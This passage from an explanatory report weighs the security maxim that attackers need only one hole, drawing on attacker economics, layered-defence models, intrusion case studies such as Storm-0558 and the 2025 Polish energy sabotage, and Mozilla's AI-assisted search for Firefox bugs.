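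| Whom she attacks | Viable targets attacked | Others attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People with a sign as informative as a mammogram | 94 | about 65,000 | about 1 in 690 |
| People with a sign 500 times as common among viable targets | 50 | about 1,000 | 1 in 21 |

The last row assumes that half of the viable targets show the sign, along with one in a thousand of the others.

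The difficulty grows quickly as viable targets get rarer, though Herley exaggerates how quickly. He writes that signs which give a 90% chance of finding a viable target when one person in 100 is viable would give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. This assumes that the chance falls in proportion to the share of viable people, an approximation that doesn't work for a probability as high as 90%. Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9%, which is ten times higher but still far too low for an attacker who needs one success in 20.

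The attacker also has to decide how picky to be. Suppose she scores everyone by how promising they look and attacks everyone above some threshold. If she sets it high, she wastes little effort but misses most of the viable targets. If she lowers it, she catches more of them (true positives) and also attacks many more duds (false positives). She should keep lowering it until the next group of people would cost her as much as it brings in. This happens when the share of viable targets she adds, divided by the share of duds she adds, equals

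((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

In Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), C is the cost of an attack on a dud and G is the net gain from a viable target. Suppose the gain is 100 times the cost and one person in 100,000 is viable. The formula then gives about 1,000, so she should stop when the next group's scores are only 1,000 times as common among viable targets as among duds. In a population of 200 million people, 2,000 are viable. How many of them she attacks depends on how well her scores separate the two groups:

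| Chance that she scores a random viable target above a random dud | Share of viable targets that she attacks | Number, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19% | 4 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 70 |
| 99% | 32% | 642 |

Herley gives 80 as the number for the 90% attacker, but this doesn't match his curves and is closer to the 95% attacker's result. In every case, the attacker never contacts most of the people who would fall for the attack and repay its cost a hundred times over, because she can't find them without also attacking so many people who wouldn't fall for it that she would lose money.

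She may have to be even more selective than this, because she can run out of money. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, she has a 37% chance of finding no victims in her first 1,000 attempts and losing $20,000. She also wouldn't know whether she had been unlucky or had misjudged the opportunity. She might therefore insist on one success in 20 even when the prize is large. She could improve her scores by studying past victims, but Herley points out that she needs good scores to find those victims in the first place.

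Everybody can therefore be vulnerable while almost nobody is attacked. If there are 10,000 kinds of attack, and each is profitable against a different 10,000th of the population, every person is a viable target for one of them. Yet with the least accurate of these scoring systems, and a gain 20 times the cost, the most profitable strategy would reach fewer than 1% of these viable targets. This is the best answer to the claim that attackers must win because a hole always exists.

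But the numbers depend heavily on what attackers can observe. Herley assumes that the scores of viable targets and duds follow two overlapping bell curves, though some signs separate the two groups much more clearly. In the web server example from the start of the report, an attacker could scan the Internet for companies still running the unpatched version. That would be an easily checked and nearly perfect sign that the exploit will work, although it would not show which companies could be made to pay.

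### Why the scammers mention Nigeria

The best-known application of this model concerns e-mails that promise a share of a stolen fortune in return for some help and, eventually, an advance payment. Of the e-mails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and 34% named another West African country. Naming Nigeria seems stupid, since many people have heard of the "Nigerian scam". The scammers lie about everything else, so they could just as easily claim to be from Switzerland.

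Herley argues that the absurdity helps the scammers. Sending the e-mails costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to days or weeks of correspondence, which is wasted if the person goes along with the story for a while and then backs out. An absurd story keeps sensible people from replying, and the few who do reply are unusually gullible.

Some invented figures show how a worse e-mail could make more money. Suppose each reply costs the scammer $50 in time and each victim eventually pays $2,000. A plausible e-mail gets 1,000 replies and 10 victims, so the scammer takes in $20,000 but spends $50,000, a loss of $30,000. A ridiculous one gets 100 replies and 6 victims, so the scammer takes in $12,000 and spends $5,000, a profit of $7,000.

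Herley infers this from the model and the wording of the e-mails. He doesn't have the scammers' accounts, and they may have copied a text that had worked before. But copying what works would lead them to the same kind of e-mail, so his explanation doesn't require them to understand statistics.

It also suggests giving attackers more false positives, an unusual defence that would benefit ordinary users even if they closed no holes. Some volunteers already reply to scammers just to waste their time, and banks could set up empty phantom accounts that look real. In one of Herley's examples, reducing the density of viable targets from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the number of victims by a factor of 45.

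### Access is not money

Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password still needs a way to keep the money. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by some irreversible route, often without realising what they are doing. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this business far more than the supply of passwords. That would explain reports that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

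Other kinds of access were worth even less. Criminals could sell hijacked computers in rich countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Herley cites estimates of tens of millions of dollars a year for all spammers together, $97 million for fake antivirus software and $10 million for messages in which a "stranded" friend asks for money.

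These figures come from around 2010 to 2012 and were much lower than the losses newspapers reported at the time. Florêncio and Herley's chapter on surveys of cybercrime losses gives a good reason to distrust the larger numbers. Most people lose nothing, so a few answers determine the total. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million, and nobody checks whether the claim is true.

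But the old figures are no longer a good guide to what criminals earn, mainly because of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Herley gave it one sentence, remarking that it works best against people without good backups. It has since become a major criminal business, run by gangs that mostly target organisations rather than home users. Their success makes his picture of poor criminals look dated, but their methods fit his analysis well. Making money from access was a real obstacle, and ransomware gets around much of it. A ransom paid in cryptocurrency needs no mule, and no bank can reverse it. The gang also doesn't have to find a buyer for the files, because it sells them back to the victim, who badly wants them.

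### Who can rely on the argument

Herley's reply is about crime for profit against large populations, where it clearly improves on the maxim because it helps ordinary users decide what to worry about. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, which reach everyone. People can give low priority to targeted attacks for which good victims are rare, hard to recognise and hard to turn into money. Herley's example is a criminal who reads someone's screen from nearby. If one screen in 100,000 is worth reading and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the criminal needs a sign that is 5,000 times as common among screens worth reading as among screens in general.

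A rich, well-known company can take much less comfort from this argument. Its wealth is concentrated and visible, which is what a targeted attacker needs. Herley rightly warns that "rich does not mean viable", since the attacker still has to get the money out, and attacking everyone on a list of billionaires is not a sure way to get rich. But ransomware has made many more rich organisations viable targets.

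Attackers can also combine the two kinds of attack, as the Nigerian scammers do. Someone could use the web server exploit on all 20,000 companies at little extra cost, look around inside the ones where it worked, and spend serious effort only on those that seem able to pay. An automated attack that wasn't aimed at the shoe retailer in particular could thus let a person read its accounts and then rob it. The profit condition still applies to the second stage, but the attacker no longer has to guess from the outside which companies are worth the effort.

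Finally, the argument doesn't cover attackers who want something other than money. Florêncio and Herley exclude those motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and anyone targeting one particular person. They also exclude "advanced persistent threats", the prolonged intrusions for which state intelligence agencies are the standard example. An agency may spend a million dollars on a file it could never sell. In the manuscript of *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calls the traditional model "appropriate in high-assurance settings", which would include the ciphers, the nuclear controls and the Army's list of informers from the last section.

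## The reply that an attack must succeed at every step

A spy who doesn't need to make a profit still has to get from the hole to the file. Professionals who defend company and government networks base their own reply to the maxim on this. They argue that after a break-in, the intruders rather than the defenders must avoid every mistake.

### Turning the maxim round

Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in intrusion detection, called this reply the intruder's dilemma in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). He had been arguing with contributors to a security mailing list, and he contrasted it with the familiar defender's dilemma. In the intruder's dilemma, a defender can begin a response after spotting a single indicator, which is any trace the intruder leaves, such as a login at an odd hour or a program that contacts an unfamiliar address. A bigger intrusion leaves more traces, so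 somebody is more likely to notice it.

Suppose an intruder has to take ten steps, and the defenders have an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. The intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Having to succeed at every step lowers the intruder's odds in the same way that having to close all 100 paths lowered the designers' odds in the earlier example.

Bejtlich conceded that in most organizations, an intruder who gains a foothold soon controls the rest of the network. Detection also depends on what the security team can see, and the team often doesn't own the computers it monitors. If a company keeps no logs, the intruder can take all ten steps without risking detection.

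David Bianco, a security strategist at the software company Splunk, calls the same idea the attacker's dilemma. *Five Lies & a Truth* (Bianco, 2022) attacks beliefs close to the four principles in Howard and LeBlanc's handbook. Bianco denies that defenders have to play fair, since they can fill a network with decoys and false information. An unknown exploit gives the attacker only a foothold, and defenders can watch for the more familiar behaviour that follows. He partly accepts that defenders must always be on duty, though he thinks automation relieves the worst of that burden. Dan Guido (2014) argued in a message to the Dailydave mailing list that attackers have limited resources too, and can't invest equally in every way of breaking in, staying in and communicating with the machines they control.

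In the 2018 essay *The worst truism in information security*, the security engineer Alex Gaynor objects mainly to the maxim's effect on people outside the field. The maxim divides systems into secure and insecure, and since every large system has some vulnerability, it implies that no large system is secure. Gaynor argues instead that defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting the vulnerabilities without detection costs more than the assets are worth. This test is close to Herley's profit condition but adds the attacker's cost of staying hidden.

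### From reconnaissance to the objective

The usual list of an intrusion's stages comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on intrusions that the company's incident team saw between 2004 and 2010, and borrowed the military term "kill chain". Applied to the shoe retailer from the start of the report, their seven stages look like this:

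1. Reconnaissance: the intruder looks for targets and finds that the retailer runs the unpatched web server.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packages the exploit with a program for controlling a computer from a distance.
3. Delivery: the intruder sends the package to the retailer's server.
4. Exploitation: the overlong file name overwrites memory, and the server runs the intruder's commands.
5. Installation: the intruder installs the remote-control program, so that access will last.
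6. Command and control: the program contacts a machine that the intruder runs and waits for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder finds the customer database, copies the card numbers and sends them out.

The maxim is mostly about stage 4, exploitation. Hutchins and colleagues thought that attackers have "no inherent advantage" over defenders who watch the whole chain, because persistent spies return repeatedly and can't practically rebuild everything each time. In their example, the defenders block an attack in December and discover that it contained a zero-day exploit. The attackers return in March with the same exploit in new packaging, delivered by a new route. The changes get past the defences at those two stages, but a defence elsewhere in the chain still holds. By June the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control. A new exploit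 doesn't help much if the defenders already recognise the intruder's other tools.

Gaynor lists several kinds of defence that make the attack harder without fixing the original flaw. Exploit mitigations work at stage 4. One of them, control flow integrity, checks that a program jumps only to places its code is supposed to reach. With that check, the long file name may only crash the retailer's server, and the intruder then needs a cleverer exploit.

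Sandboxing limits what a program can do after somebody has hijacked it. If the web server can read only pictures of shoes, an intruder who controls it needs another vulnerability to reach the customer database. Companies can also reduce what a thief gets at the last stage, for instance by storing passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that are hard to turn back into the originals.

Monitoring covers the stages after the break-in. For example, if a server that normally fetches one customer's order at a time suddenly requests 40,000 customer records, the software raises an alert. Staff then disconnect the server, change the passwords it held and install the patch. Monitoring also slows down intruders who never set off an alert, because they have to work carefully to avoid one.

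Someone who judged security by counting holes would give the retailer no credit for any of this. But Gaynor warns that thinking in terms of cost makes it possible to be wrong with great confidence. For example, a company may plan for bored teenagers and then be attacked by Russian military intelligence. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their mitigations are to bypass, and he recommends hiring people to attack the system rather than guessing. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, an essay sympathetic to Lockheed Martin's approach, says that it is very hard and expensive to carry out, and that organisations without large intelligence teams probably cannot afford it.

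### How much the layers add

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University has worked out how quickly protection grows as layers of defence are added. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes two strategies. In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one layer will stop each attack. In a delay, every layer may eventually give way, but each holds the attacker up long enough for somebody to notice. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines what happens to both strategies when there are very many attackers and each tries something different, as AI might allow.

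For a blockade, suppose there are n layers, each of which fails with probability p, and N independent attempts. One attempt gets through all the layers with probability p^n, so the chance of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn's example uses layers that fail 43% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

| Layers | Chance that one attempt gets through | Chance of a breach in 5 attempts | Chance of a breach in 1,000,000 attempts |
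|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4,600 | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 15 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.002% | 96% |
| 20 | 1 in 21 million | under 0.001% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 1 in 1.5 billion | under 0.001% | 0.07% |

Ten weak layers are enough to stop five attempts but have almost no chance of stopping a million. Adding 15 equally weak layers brings the risk from a million attempts below the risk that ten layers left against five. Each extra layer lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attempts, so the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attempts.

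The delay strategy depends on how fast each side works. Suppose defenders discover an active intruder after one day on average, and each layer takes the intruder a day to get past. The chance of getting past one layer unseen is then e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance for ten layers is about 1 in 22,000. If the intruder needs only half a day per layer, the chance for ten layers rises to 1 in 148. Doubling the number of layers would undo this, as would detecting intruders twice as fast. If both sides speed up equally, each attack is as likely to fail as before, but the attacker can make more attacks in the same time. That makes relative speed a bigger worry than the number of attackers. Bianco expects AI to cut the time defenders have to react from days or hours to minutes, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*.

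Lohn's last model allows attackers to learn. When an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker, who can move on to the next. But every attempt carries a risk of detection, and after a detection the defenders throw the attacker out and repair all the layers. If d is the chance of detection per attempt, Lohn puts one attacker's chance of getting through unseen at

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

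Suppose a system has 15 layers, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking a layer on each attempt and a 5% chance of being detected on each failure. Breaking a layer takes 20 attempts on average, 19 of them failures, so the exponent in the formula is 15 × 19 = 285. The attacker's chance of getting through every layer undetected is then about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 such attackers, the chance of at least one breach is just under 5%.

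This is too optimistic because it assumes every attacker has average luck, when the defender has to worry about those who break several layers on the first or second try. On each attempt, the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and the defenders have a 5% chance of catching the attacker, so which happens first is roughly a coin toss. Breaking 15 layers means winning 15 tosses in a row, which about one attacker in 33,000 will do. Out of 100,000 attackers, about three would get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 95% (between 87% and 99%, depending on whether a successful attempt can also raise the alarm).

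Lohn's general conclusion still holds after the correction, since 21 or 22 layers would bring the risk below 5%. He also leaves out an advantage for the defender, since changing a password after catching one intruder locks out everyone else who had learned it. But the model also assumes that attackers don't share what they find, though sharing would help them. And 22 layers would be a lot for a real company because, as Lohn notes, defences cost money, slow down work and annoy the people who have to use them.

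### When one failure opens every layer

All these calculations assume that the layers fail independently. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause defeats several layers at once. Let q be the chance that attackers find a flaw which gets them past every layer. The blockade formula becomes

L = q + (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p^n)^N]

This probability can't fall below q, however large n is. If q is 1%, then 25 of Lohn's layers leave a 1.07% chance of a breach in a million attempts, and 100 layers leave 1%. At that point the defender can only lower the chance further by reducing q.

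In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 showed how much a common-mode failure can expose. When someone logs in to Microsoft's e-mail service, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and accepts the token from then on. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, reports that the group had somehow obtained one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organisations' accounts too. With the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

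Storm-0558 forged tokens, so it could skip the login even if a customer had strong passwords and a second check by telephone. The group, which the board's report links to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, at 22 organisations. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

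A defence that didn't depend on the login ended the intrusion. The State Department had paid extra for detailed logs of who opened which mailbox, and its staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag odd patterns in them. The alert went off in June 2023. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. Microsoft then blocked tokens signed with the key and replaced it, according to an advisory by the FBI and CISA, the American cyber defence agency. Bejtlich could fairly cite the case as support, since one indicator was enough to reveal the intrusion. But by then the group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's e-mails.

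Some popular advice may increase the risk of common-mode failure. In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, Zeltser recommends choke points, such as sending every login through one sign-on service, where the company can check it properly. This probably helps most companies, because they are bad at guarding forty separate logins. But an attacker who defeats the sign-on service has defeated it for all forty. In the formula, a choke point lowers p and may raise q.

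### A sabotage campaign in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to wreck equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The sabotage caused a common-mode failure in one case, and detection stopped it in another. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes what happened at the farms and the plant.

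On paper, the wind and solar farms had several layers of defense. Remote users had to log in, a firewall filtered the traffic, and many of the farms had divided their networks into separate segments. But at every farm, one device did all three jobs. Its login page was open to the Internet and did not require a second proof of identity, and an intruder with administrator's rights on the device could reach every segment. Many of the controllers still had the manufacturer's default passwords. The attackers corrupted or erased these controllers' software, and the grid operator lost its connection to the farms, although they continued to generate electricity. At some farms, a control-room computer had a different password. The attackers failed to guess it and left that computer undamaged, as one would expect from an independent layer.

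The intruders had far more time at the heating plant. Suspicious activity dated back to March, though CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same people were behind all of it. Over the following months, an intruder studied the industrial control systems. Monitoring software flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords, but the intruder still copied the entire database of user accounts in July. On 29 December the attackers used the plant's own administration tools to distribute a wiper, a program that destroys files. The antivirus software missed it, and it was already running on more than 100 machines when the monitoring software stopped it. The monitoring software had detected changes to its canary files, which are there only to trigger an alarm if altered. A slightly modified version of the wiper failed the same day.

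The attackers also damaged the disks of some servers by another route, but the heating was not interrupted. Under the maxim, they had won by the spring. Yet after they had passed almost every stage of Lockheed Martin's chain, one alarm at the last stage was enough to keep them from getting what they wanted. The case gives less support to the idea that a defender needs only one detection, because the alert about the stolen passwords didn't get the intruder out. A detection helps only if it leads a person or software to act in time.

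CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The alarm came too late to prevent the attackers from shutting down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators reacted quickly enough that the outage was short and nobody lost heating. Even after an attacker reaches the last stage, the operators' response can affect how much harm follows.

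### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures on detection come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, at 14 days for investigations in 2025, up from 11 the year before. A summary by the website Fixed Intel gives 146 days for 2015. Defenders have likely improved a great deal since then, but a change in the mix of attackers has likely shortened the median too, because ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment.

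| Who first revealed the intrusion | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

In 44% of the ransomware cases, the intruders stayed hidden until they chose to be noticed. Spies stayed hidden longer, with a median dwell time of 122 days, and intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they have deleted the record of how the intruder got in.

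Mandiant also found that criminals were leaving defenders less time to act on early warnings. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs its partner's tools during the break-in. An alert that looks minor may be the only one defenders get before a more dangerous gang has access.

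These figures don't measure how often intruders fail, because Mandiant doesn't see the intrusions that a company stops by itself in the first hour, or the ones that nobody ever discovers. But the figures do show that the intruder's dilemma describes what defenders could achieve, and that many don't achieve it.

An intruder's traces are hard to find partly because they lie among a much larger number of innocent events. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intruder. Its software flags all ten, along with 0.1% of the rest. The staff then have to go through about 1,010 alerts every day, of which about one in a hundred is real. The defender here has the same problem that Herley's targeted attacker has in finding a viable victim.

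### Where getting in is enough

The maxim describes breaking in much better than it describes achieving the attacker's goal. An organisation with many computers and employees should expect somebody to get in sooner or later. But to get the card numbers or stop the heating, the intruder must then complete several more steps, and defenders who can see and respond to those steps have a real chance of interrupting the attack.

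The reply is weakest where few steps remain after entry. Lohn points out that a web service open to the Internet may have few lines of defence against some attacks. One is SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Another exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords. In both cases the request that breaks in can also return the data, so defenders may have no later chance to catch the attacker. Storm-0558's forged tokens were similar, since the whole purpose of the attack was to open the mailbox.

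Spies have been moving towards routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which usually can't run monitoring software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that break into these devices and use the devices' own tools to copy the traffic passing through them, including passwords. The intruders may never need to touch a computer that the security team is watching.

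## The reply that one repair protects everyone

A company that can't detect an intruder on its router may still be protected if another customer notices an intrusion on its own and tells the router's maker, which can then write a patch and send it to everyone who owns the device. The State Department's alert about the forged Microsoft tokens helped others this way, because blocking the stolen key also shut the intruders out of the other victims' mailboxes.

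The maxim compares one attacker with one defender, but the 20,000 companies in the web server example share a defender, the maker of the software. Suppose the maker spends $50,000 finding and fixing the missing length check and testing the new version. That comes to $2.50 per company, far less than any of them would have paid to do the work alone.

Attackers can copy an exploit as cheaply as the maker can copy a patch, but every use of a secret exploit risks revealing it. Suppose a zero-day exploit costs $1,000,000 to develop, and each use carries a 2% chance that the victim will discover the exploit and report it to the maker. The attacker gets 50 uses on average, so each must be worth at least $20,000 to break even. If better monitoring raises the chance to 10%, the attacker gets only ten uses on average, and each must be worth at least $100,000. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026),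 a post by the maker of the Firefox browser, describes the industry's working aim as making exploits too expensive for casual use, since browser makers didn't expect to eliminate them.

### Defences that multiply

Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, accepts much of the pessimists' case in *Defense at Hyperscale*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference. He cites Schell's tiger teams and *Computers at Risk*, and agrees that a dollar spent on attack has bought far more than a dollar spent on defence. He then asks which past defences did most to reverse this. A good defence must have advantage, meaning that a dollar of defence buys more than a dollar of attack, and scale, meaning that the same dollar brings 10, 100 or even 1,000,000 times the benefit.

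Automatic updates come first on his list, which he drew from the work of the New York Cyber Task Force, a group of experts. The list also includes secure default settings, the simple firewalls in home routers, and address space layout randomization, which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses so that an exploit can't rely on finding them. Compliance checklists rank lowest because they usually cost the defender much more than the attacker. The ranking is based on experts' judgement, and the multipliers are goals rather than measurements.

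Still, there is a good reason to put automatic updates first. If each of the 20,000 companies spends $200 of staff time testing and installing the web server's patch, together they spend $4 million, 80 times what the maker spent writing it. Most of the cost of a shared repair can come from testing and installation that each company does separately, and automatic updating removes much of that cost.

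Sending everyone the same update also creates a new way to fail. In 2020, intruders who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid their own code in an update that up to 18,000 customers installed. Companies also share a repair only because their software had the same flaw. To reduce that exposure, Healey mentions the security specialist Dan Geer's idea that the maker recompile a program after every 100th download, so that an exploit which works on one batch may fail on the next. The maker would still have only one source code to correct, but customers could no longer check that their downloaded program matched it.

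### When it pays to wait

Böhme and Moore developed a model in 2009, the iterated weakest link, in which a defender may do well to leave some holes open. The defender has several routes to protect and doesn't know for certain which is cheapest to attack. In each round, the attacker takes the cheapest open route, if the attack is profitable, and steals part of the value of what lies behind it. The defender learns which route the attacker took and can close it before the next round. A defender who knows the attacker's costs should close the cheap routes in advance, but one who is very unsure may do better to wait and learn from the attacks where to spend money.

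In an invented example, a company has 20 possible attack routes, and protecting each one costs $10,000 a year. Only three are worth attacking, but the company doesn't know which. Each successful attack costs it $40,000, and one attack comes each year until the company has protected all three.

| Strategy | Cost of protection over five years | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close all 20 routes at the start | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
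| Close each route after an attack on it | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Guess the right three at the start | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

Waiting costs about a fifth as much as complete protection. It remains cheaper until a single attack costs more than about $303,000. So waiting would be foolish for the Army's list of informers, where the first loss is the one that matters, and it doesn't work against a spy whom nobody notices. But it makes good sense for many ordinary businesses, and more still for companies that use the same software and tell each other about attacks, since one victim's loss can then teach all the others. (Each of them would, of course, prefer somebody else to be that victim.)

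### Dense and sparse supplies of flaws

Repairs protect people from known attacks, but whether they also leave attackers with less to find depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose an attacker secretly holds one flaw, and the maker fixes 50 flaws picked at random from the same product. The fixes have a 50% chance of including the attacker's flaw if the product has 100 flaws (a sparse supply), but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it has 100,000 (a dense supply). Anderson's product with a million bugs is an extreme case of a dense supply.

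The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave a rule of thumb of about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of industrial code, which implies 10,000 such bugs in a product with 30 million lines. The post was commenting on a study that had found little sign that the number of remaining bugs was shrinking.

In that study, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a public database to see when people had found the flaws in particular releases of software. If each repair makes the next flaw harder to find, the rate of discovery should fall roughly as follows:

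rate = N × b × exp(−bt)

Here N is the number of flaws at the start, b reflects how quickly people find them, and t is the age of the release. Fitting the curve to the dates gives an estimate of N. But Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery from the data, which would mean that years of repairs had barely reduced the number of flaws. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0 showed no convincing decline in the rate. Red Hat 6.2 did, though other factors might have explained it.

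Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about honest researchers. Publishing a flaw along with its patch starts a wave of attacks on people who haven't installed the patch, while keeping quiet does harm only if a criminal finds the same flaw. If p is the chance of that, publication reduces the expected cost of intrusions only when

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

C_private is the damage that criminals do while only they know about the flaw, and C_public is the damage after everyone knows. If these are $10 million and $90 million, publication reduces the expected damage only if the chance of rediscovery is above 90%. This is a serious objection to the idea that every repair helps, but it depends on slow patching. If automatic updates cut C_public to $5 million, the threshold falls to 33%.

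Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the same question on OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD's flaws weren't running out, those of less careful products presumably weren't either. They took the version of May 1998 as their starting point and traced every flaw they could find in the public records of the next seven and a half years back to the version that introduced it. Of 140 flaws, 87 had been there from the start. Grouping their counts by period shows the decline:

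| Period after the May 1998 release | Original flaws repaired |
|---|---|
| First two and a half years | 39 |
| Next two and a half years | 33 |
| Last two and a half years | 15 |

The decline was slow, and the median original flaw survived at least 2.6 years. Flaws in the Linux kernel seem to have lasted longer, about five years, according to a 2010 analysis by Jon Corbet that *Security bug lifetime* (2016) cites. New code also added another 53 flaws to OpenBSD in the same period.

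Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, which weakens this evidence. Reports can fall because few flaws remain or because researchers have lost interest. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, ending in 2020. It found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Six years later, a new way of searching turned up hundreds of flaws in Firefox within weeks, some 15 or 20 years old. The falling rate of reports had apparently reflected how many flaws were left that people could find with their existing methods.

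### How often two people find the same flaw

A dense supply of flaws would matter less if defenders tended to find the ones attackers had already found. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had kept secret between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. On average, an exploit and its flaw survived for 6.9 years after discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's collection.

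In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris instead examined more than 4,300 flaws reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for flaws that two people had reported independently, and estimated that this happens to 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

If an agency holds ten secret flaws and the flaws are independent, the chance that somebody else finds at least one of them within a year is about 44% at RAND's rate and between 80% and 89% at the higher rates.

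Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of flaw each study counted. The private group looked for flaws it could exploit and keep secret, so it had reason to search where others didn't. Herr and his colleagues studied popular programs whose code many researchers search, often with similar tools and in the hope of rewards. RAND's data also can't show whether a second intelligence agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, so its rate is probably too low. In Herr's study, a second report becomes unlikely once the maker has fixed the flaw, which hides some rediscoveries. But the maker's records also include easy flaws that no agency would expect to keep secret for long.

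Neither study quite measures the chance that a defender will find the flaw a particular attacker holds, which is the figure the maxim's critics need. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary research usually left a given secret exploit intact in any one year. But the rate of rediscovery depends on how many people search and how similar their methods are, and both can change quickly.

### Why more searching can hurt before it helps

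Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the result can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Searching for software flaws is one of their examples.

In a simplified case, a product has 100 flaws, and the maker and the attacker each independently find the same share of them. The maker fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the maker missed.

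| Share that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

While both sides know little, more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the maker hasn't seen. Beyond the halfway point, the maker finds more and more of the flaws that the attacker has found. This pattern is the same whether the product starts with 100 flaws or 100,000, but the attacker has a thousand times as many unrepaired flaws in the second case. The number matters for the maxim because even an average of one remaining flaw gives the attacker a 63% chance of having at least one.

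The calculation favors defenders by assuming that the supply of holes is constant and that everybody installs a repair at once. But it also assumes that the two sides search independently, which favors attackers. If both use the same tools, their discoveries will overlap more, and the turning point will come earlier. Until recently, nobody could search large products thoroughly enough to find the turning point.

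### The search of Firefox

In early 2026, Mozilla began to search Firefox for security bugs with AI models from Anthropic. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, engineers gave the model a file, told it there was a bug in that part of the code, and asked it to find the bug and build a test that would trigger it. They ran many such searches at once on separate virtual machines. The tests were essential because earlier models had produced plausible reports of problems that didn't exist. Now the model could run its test and drop the idea if the browser didn't misbehave. People then removed duplicates, judged how serious each bug was and wrote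 the repairs.

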